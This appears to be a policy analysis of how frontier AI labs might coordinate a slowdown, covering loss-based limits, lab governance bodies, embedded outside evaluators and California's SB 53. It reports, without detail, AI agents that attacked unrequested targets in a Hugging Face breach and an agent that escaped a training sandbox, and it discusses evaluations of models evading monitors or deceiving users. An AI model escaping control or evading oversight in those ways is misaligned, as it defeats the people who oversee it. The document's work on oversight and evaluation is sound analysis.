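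Whether the marginal risk argument works depends on the kind of danger. An attacker who wants help with a weapon needs only one unprotected model, so a second one may add little risk. But each model that acts on its own is a separate danger. If one careless lab's model had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a second such model with an independent 10% chance would raise the total to 19% (1 − 0.9²), so the second lab couldn't fairly call the risk it added negligible.

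OpenAI's Charter goes much further, because it commits OpenAI to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI first. It suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would naturally be the one to judge whether these conditions were met. To apply the clause, its leaders would have to admit to investors who had funded OpenAI to win that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy.

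In a later statement of its principles, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. This is a prediction, and OpenAI doesn't say what would trigger such a period, so it would be very hard to show that it had broken a commitment.

### The call to slow down

In 2026 the labs moved from writing clauses about each other to proposing joint limits. In June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports. But Anthropic also said a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop "under the same conditions", according to The Daily BS (2026). In July, more than a thousand lab employees, including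 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported.

By September Amodei wanted to start slowing down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

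He proposed that labs keep training models but slow down enough to make them safe, and he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, labs admit embedded evaluators, a step Anthropic committed to on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take the first step whatever its rivals did, but only the second and third would slow those rivals down.

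Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly said they agreed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic boss Amodei calls for AI slowdown*. Their agreement made it a little more likely that each would hold back, but it required no sacrifice from them and set no date or limit. Shortly before, Pachocki had argued that labs could not address the risks alone and that governments and companies needed common standards, according to Outlook Business.

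In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could protect the leading lab's position, though this doesn't show that Amodei was insincere. A leading lab that wants others to trust its motives therefore has good reason to let someone else set the limits.

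The accord signed at the White House on September 29 was closer to a joint pledge than a limit on the speed of AI development. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) adds that the signatories left open the possibility of turning it into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may help labs trust each other's safeguards, but a moral obligation does little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each lab gains by racing even if it trusts its rival completely.

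### A shared limit on prediction

OpenAI's November proposal came closer to something labs could measure. Its yardstick is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of text, before reinforcement learning. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the fragment of text that actually came next at position i, then over N fragments

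loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code, where lower means better prediction, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. This is equivalent to going from a choice among 2.7 equally likely options to a choice among 2.1.

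Pachocki suggested that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No lab would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a stated milestone. This is an if-then commitment with the same threshold for every lab, so a lab that stopped at the limit could expect its rivals to stop there too.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea on November 30. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism of the post is fair, since a limit without a number can't stop anyone, but labs could still add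 one.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most basic is that it doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives figures for four OpenAI models, with capability measured by an Anthropic index.

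| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that a lab can shift its score by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. If labs can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Each lab also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two labs' scores are falling, but not the scores themselves.

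These objections rule out a cap on loss as the only limit, but it could still be useful as one of several. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov found that among models whose weights anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the best scores (95% range 35% to 75%). If the same held at the leading labs, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap (range 16 to 34). Ivanov doubts that the estimate would transfer directly, because labs under a cap would work harder on other ways to improve their models. He therefore treats it as the most a cap could slow progress.

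Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That would be harder to game but would give labs more to argue about. Anthropic has already struggled to define the last measure for its own policy.

The exchange did show two rivals cooperating on a small scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. OpenAI published them anyway, and Anthropic answered with its own 12 days later. A lab gives up far less by publishing a chart than by delaying a model, but labs could build trust this way before they risk anything larger.

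### Is a lone pause pointless?

The case against pausing alone is strongest in the prisoner's dilemma. When one lab pauses, its rival gets a payoff of 5 from racing and 4 from joining the pause, so it races. In the stag hunt, the rival gets 3 from racing and 4 from joining, so it should join if it believes the pause will last. Anyone who says a lone pause is pointless is therefore assuming a lot about what rivals want.

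A pause can be worthwhile even if it only sometimes persuades the rival. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of holding back if the lab races. Racing is worth 1.6 in the first game, so pausing is better if it raises that chance above 40% (4 × 0.4 = 1.6). In the second game, racing is worth 2.2, so the pause has to raise the chance above 55%. To do that, the pause would probably have to change the rival's payoffs, by convincing its leaders that the danger is real or by bringing in a government.

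A pause could act as a credible warning because the lab gives up revenue to make it. When a lab calls AI dangerous but keeps selling its model, the warning may be advertising. OpenAI's August pause gives this argument only limited support, since no other major lab announced one at the time. But a few weeks later, Amodei named the Hugging Face breach as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The details of the breach seem to have persuaded him more than the pause did, so a lab that pauses should publish as much as it safely can about what alarmed it.

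Anthropic may have little to publish. When it announced its 2026 policy, it said its own uncertainty about the tests had left it with a weak case for joint action. It had more success with less demanding measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies later built similar filters against biological weapons.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way a lab's safety practices can spread to its rivals. Amodei asks new recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company. It could therefore spread a filter or a published report, but a lab that stopped development for years would lose much of the influence that leads others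 to copy it.

OpenAI has stayed competitive despite its pauses. One of them, in September, followed an agent's escape from a training sandbox and came "at a real competitive cost", according to OpenAI. A lab could limit its losses by pausing for a stated number of weeks, publishing its evidence and resuming if nobody followed. That would not work for a pause tied to security against the most capable state hackers. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, such security is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community, so a lab that promised to wait for it might have to wait for a government to act.

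Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is hard to reconcile with the company's policy, under which Anthropic has a reason not to stop if careless rivals would continue and set the pace of development. Amodei may think some dangers are so bad that a lab should refuse to contribute to them, even if refusing changes nothing. That is a respectable position, but Anthropic's policy contains no such rule.

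### What verification and competition law would have to allow

A joint limit requires someone with inside access to every lab. A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell what is running there, and a lab can breach a limit with a model it never releases. Rivals will not show their code to each other, so Amodei relies on embedded evaluators to check whether labs keep their commitments. The evaluators could tell rivals whether a lab was within the limit without revealing how it trained its models.

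An industry standards body could do part of this work. Anthropic's policy suggests that standards-setting organisations or auditors could review safety arguments and enforce their quality through voluntary mechanisms until governments act. To apply a limit on loss, such a body would need to run every model, in the same format, on test material that no lab had trained on. It would also have to measure loss per character or byte, because models divide text into fragments of different sizes. These steps would make scores comparable, but the body would still need to measure what models gain from reinforcement learning.

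Competition law is a harder obstacle. When rivals agree to develop products more slowly, they can look like a cartel restricting supply. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Good intentions may not be a defence in the United States. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that competition would endanger the public. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

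The law would have to let labs agree on a limit and give a common evaluator confidential facts about their training. If they are in the prisoner's dilemma, it would also have to allow a penalty. An agreement among competitors to cut off a lab that broke the rules, for example by asking chip suppliers not to serve it, could itself be an illegal boycott. The US Department of Justice can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer does not stop a private party from suing. The labs would face less legal risk if a government set both the limit and the penalty, because they would then be obeying a rule instead of making one together.

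Labs can avoid some of the legal risk if each publishes its own conditional promise, as Anthropic did in its appendix. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, also asks labs to adopt the common limits individually. Regulators might still ask whether such public promises amount to an agreement. Each lab would also remain free to withdraw, so separate promises could hold in the first game, where labs mainly need reassurance, but would probably fail in the second, where each lab gains by withdrawing.

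## Boards, staff and outside evaluators as enforcers

When neither rivals nor a government holds a lab to its promises, someone inside or close to the company has to, such as a director, an employee, or an outside evaluator who works on site. These people can enforce a commitment only if they can see a breach and act on it, and they will hesitate if the executives they are checking can remove them. The table compares the main candidates for this role at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026.

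| Enforcer | What it can see | What it can stop | Who appoints it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports after executives approve them, internal criticism of them, regular briefings | A decision that relies heavily on marginal risk; a choice of outside reviewer | The existing trustees | Shareholders may be able to change its powers |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | What it requests from management; some evaluators' uncut findings | Any release | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The same board |
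| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Nearly everything | Development and releases, which need the officer's approval | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Other staff | Whatever their clearance allows | Nothing by right, but they can report, object or leave | Management | Management |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | Nothing, but it can publish | Anthropic; the Trust approves reviewers of Risk Reports | Anthropic |
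| OpenAI's four outside assessors | Agreed models, records and tests | Nothing, but they can publish within limits | OpenAI | OpenAI, and the pilots expire anyway |

### The Trust and the Foundation

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's main power is to choose Anthropic's directors. According to Fortune's account of Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, the Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Outside shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to drop a costly safeguard or to keep one.

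The founders lose this control only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Amodei, who runs the company, is one of the seven. The Trust's power has no end date, but the company's rules allow for amendments. When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. If shareholders still have that option after the share sale, it will probably be hard to use without the founders' votes.

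Replacing directors is slow, and the Trust has few ways to intervene in a particular decision. Anthropic's executives approve a Risk Report and decide what happens to the models it covers before they send it to the board and the Trust. Both bodies also have to approve the report if marginal risk plays a "major role" in it. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so management can probably decide for itself whether marginal risk played a major role.

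In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust a say over outside reviews, which makes it harder for the company to pick a lenient reviewer. The Trust still only advises on changes to the policy.

OpenAI's equivalent, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and has more direct power. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own thresholds.

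However, when those terms took effect, the Foundation and the company had almost the same directors, including Altman. The committee's chair could not sit on the company's board, which gives the committee some separation, but it still depends on management for most of its information. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems explained the decision, and outsiders can't tell whether the committee had any part in making it.

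A board may also be unable to enforce a decision it has the legal authority to make. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its right to dismiss Altman. More than 90% of employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were set to leave the board. Because the board had explained its decision poorly, few people had a reason to support it. A committee that halted a popular model could face the same pressure and would need evidence it could show staff.

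### What employees can do

Employees forced a board to bring back an executive in 2023, but they weren't enforcing a rule. Anthropic employees who want to enforce one would usually start by reporting a possible breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer also approves decisions about models, makes sure the Responsible Scaling Policy has enough resources and settles what its wording means. Few people are better placed to notice a breach, but the officer may have approved the decision being reported.

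Anthropic has partly dealt with this conflict. Staff can complain anonymously, and they can go to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among those who receive it. The February policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive. In March 2026 Anthropic published a separate reporting policy that added channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. This should help people who are unsure and don't want to accuse a colleague.

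Anthropic has to investigate each complaint and protect the person who made it from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates, which include complaints that turned out to be unfounded. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about a confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk, but telling the public is optional. So if Anthropic discloses nothing in a given year, outsiders can't tell whether it received no complaints or twenty. It could publish the number of complaints in each Risk Report without identifying anyone.

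An employee who can't resolve a concern internally can go public, unless a contract prevents it. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, at the risk of losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Anthropic promises that any non-disparagement clause it offers will leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. If the clause were secret, outsiders could mistake a former employee's silence for contentment. But the promise doesn't
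 free people to publish confidential documents, so a former employee could say that Anthropic had broken its policy and still be unable to prove it. The law protects some disclosures regardless of what a lab promises.

Anthropic also relied on its staff to check redactions. When it adopted the February policy, it argued that many employees would see the full Risk Reports and could object if the public version left out too much. The argument is weaker now that Anthropic guarantees the full text to fewer employees, though this smaller group may be enough if it includes some who had no part in writing the report.

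Resignations may reveal little about whether a lab has kept its rules, though they attract far more attention than internal complaints. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI, calling its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's departure is especially worrying because he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. But a lab can fully follow its framework and still have a broken culture, so outsiders can't tell from his criticism whether OpenAI skipped a gate or left out a test.

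### METR at Anthropic

In the past, outside evaluators mostly had limited access to models and often tested them just before release. In the pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

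Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains how the company began to carry out Amodei's promise to admit embedded evaluators, who see material that Anthropic won't publish and report their conclusions. Six METR staff now have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions, but it cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

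The older terms were much worse for METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, a favorable review is less informative when the company could have blocked an unfavorable one.

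METR published two reports on November 5 using its new access. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

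Readers of the second report therefore have to take a lot on trust, and METR found that much of the hidden evidence could support several interpretations. The agreement did let METR disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and say whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than cutting material without telling readers, because they know where evidence is missing.

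The report also had an effect outside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) linked it to new concern about AI building its own successors and to calls for regulation. METR can give legislators a reason to act even though it cannot stop a training run itself.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' own announcements and on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

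| Assessor | What it studies | Access | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing monitors missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
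| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks; a few models, selected tests and many past transcripts | May not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and also publishes some findings |

These are useful investigations, but they fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, which is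 likely to discourage anyone who wants to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Altman's pledge had no deadline, so OpenAI could still fulfil it.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the pilot.

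OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had already listed time to fix problems among its principles for outside assessors. A delay is harder to justify when assessors find that a model deceives its users, because customers could protect themselves if they knew.

Transluce can't publish findings about internal models, which could be the most important restriction. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so if Transluce had studied it under these terms, it could not have told the public anything about the results. It would have had to give them to the Safety and Security Committee, which is due to receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redaction to the committee.

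### Who pays

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. AI companies have given METR access to models and free tokens, the units they bill by. The evaluators receive no fees under these arrangements, so they have to fund salaries from other sources, and the lab still controls resources they need for their work.

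Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consulting firm. Each expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation, which could solve the shortage of staff. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when customers trust the models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. A levy on all the labs, paid into a fund that none of them controlled, would at least prevent one displeased lab from cutting off an evaluator's income.

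### Following the procedure and being right

The outside reviewer of Anthropic's procedures can check each year whether each Risk Report came out on time, whether the right people approved it and whether the board received its quarterly updates. These questions have fairly definite answers, which a competent auditor could find in the company's records without knowing much about AI.

Checking whether a model is safe is different from checking whether a company followed its procedures. A reviewer has to understand the tests, look for dangers the company missed and decide whether the argument supports the conclusion. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR also published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. The February report could have passed every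 procedural check despite its weakness. Conversely, Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 broke its procedure, but there is no sign that they made a model more dangerous.

Auditors could learn more about safety from procedural review when Anthropic's policy still listed the safeguards for future models, because they could check whether the company had those safeguards. They learn little from checking only that someone wrote and approved an argument.

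Anthropic's policy provides for outside experts to judge the argument itself, but it requires a full review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has cuts so large that readers can't assess its conclusions. Williams and Freund criticised these conditions as narrow. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each declare that the cuts are that large, so management can't block a review on this point alone. The timing is a weakness because reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, by which time the executives have already decided. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

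### Access or distance

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people for the job, any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and it is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's conflict rules for reviewers of Risk Reports cover financial interests, family, romantic partners and housemates, but not friends.

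Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies. An outsider who tested only the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because it arose much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

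Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose a distant evaluator has a 10% chance of finding a serious problem and always reports it. An embedded evaluator has a 60% chance of finding it, but because of redactions, friendships or fear of losing access, reports it only a fraction r of the time. The embedded evaluator reveals more problems whenever

0.6r > 0.1, or r > 1/6

So even if the evaluator with more access suppressed half of what it found, it would still reveal three times as many problems as the distant one. On these numbers, the evaluator with more access is much more useful. But a compromised evaluator can also give people too much confidence. Suppose the initial chance of a serious problem is 30%, and the evaluator never raises false alarms. If it reports half of what it finds and reports nothing this time, the chance of a problem is still about 23%. Readers who believed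 it reported everything would put the chance at 15%.

The fraction r will probably also vary with the stakes. An evaluator can easily publish a mild criticism of a model already on sale, but will find it harder to publish one that could stop a launch worth billions, when the lab has the most reason to redact or delay the review or end the arrangement. The reviews so far are encouraging evidence of METR's candour, but they don't show what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop, because it rated the overall risk as low in November.

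Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and the regulator can penalize the bank. METR's evaluators are embedded without that backing. Closer access and better tests won't provide it, although expertise and repeatable tests do matter, as Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face stressed, according to EconoTimes.

A lab could reduce the problem by having the people who can detect a breach of its standards report to people with the power to stop it. OpenAI has begun to do this by sending Transluce's full findings to a committee that can halt a release. Anthropic could have METR report to the Trust and give the Trust the sole right to end METR's access. Anthropic created the Trust, so METR would still not be fully independent. But an executive who wanted to remove an inconvenient evaluator would first have to persuade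 trustees who own no stock in the company.

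## Laws that hold a lab to its own policy

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI labs to follow the safety policies they write for themselves, and the state attorney general can sue a lab that doesn't. Unlike an evaluator, whose access a lab can end, the attorney general is outside the lab's control.

### How SB 53 works

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties apply to companies that train such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold may exclude many models. Kaplan wrote in December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

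A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased model weights and reviews the risk before a release or extensive internal use. But the statute doesn't specify where to set the thresholds or how strong the safeguards should be.

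The developer must then "implement" and "comply with" its framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under the framework and their results. It can include this summary in a system card. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

Under SB 53, a developer may change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's own policy is stricter and commits the company to publishing changes by the day they take effect. Under the statute alone, a lab could loosen a rule on June 1, launch a model on June 2 and publish the change on June 30. The attorney general might argue that the old text still bound the lab on June 2, since the law requires it to follow a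 published framework, but the statute doesn't settle the point. SB 53 therefore gives a lab more reason to follow its rules but does little to discourage it from changing them.

A breach can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Even the smallest company covered has revenue of about $500 million a year, or $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. The statute has no rule for counting violations, and a long breach might count as many. A lab probably has more to fear from the lawsuit itself, which could force it to hand over internal records.

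Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. If that office is busy or uninterested, a customer or rival can't sue instead. American sponsors of clinical trials also had a legal duty to report, and many ignored it when nobody enforced it.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer is following its framework. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's February Risk Report, for example, didn't mention that filters were missing on the contractor platforms, because the company had overlooked the problem. The omission seems to have been in good faith, but a court could still ask whether it was reasonable for Anthropic not to have checked.

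The attorney general will rarely learn of a breach unless someone inside the company reports it. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a violation to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone in the company with authority to address it. Because breaking the framework is itself a violation, the law protects them when they report a skipped test, even if the test would have found nothing. An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

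These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they don't cover talking to journalists. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also give the covered staff an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their complaints. Officers and directors receive the complaints every quarter, but the company doesn't have to share a complaint with an officer accused in it, including the chief executive.

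### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that made it similar to SB 53. The act does not bind any lab until it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Union's AI Act holds labs to their own policies less directly. It requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

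| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Applies to signatories; fines under the AI Act possible since August 2026 |
| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
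| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The European fine grows with turnover, so a lab with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The code also requires more of the framework itself. A signatory has to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and give the AI Office the framework's full text.

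### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had treated as having High cyber capability. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed it could not. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous". If a court agreed, that would probably help OpenAI, because it is hard to punish a company for breaking a rule with two reasonable readings.

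In May, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four kinds of risk and describes tiers from 1 to 3. According to the document, OpenAI reviews the tiers for each kind of risk when it decides whether the remaining danger is acceptable.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations.

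The complaint is stronger for some risks than for others. The last column of the table is a judgement.

| Risk | Tiers in the governance framework | What OpenAI published about Astra | Strength of the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tier 3 closely matches the Critical threshold | A Critical rating | Weak, since only the label is missing |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The tiers resemble the High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry | An assessment under the Preparedness Framework | Fairly weak |
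| Harmful manipulation | None defined; the approach is "exploratory" | No rating | Weak, since there was no tier to assign |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Tests of alignment and monitoring, but no overall rating | Strong |

OpenAI's framework says that the company currently estimates how severe and how probable the harm from loss of control would be. If OpenAI made that estimate for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary with the result. If it made no estimate, it departed from its framework.

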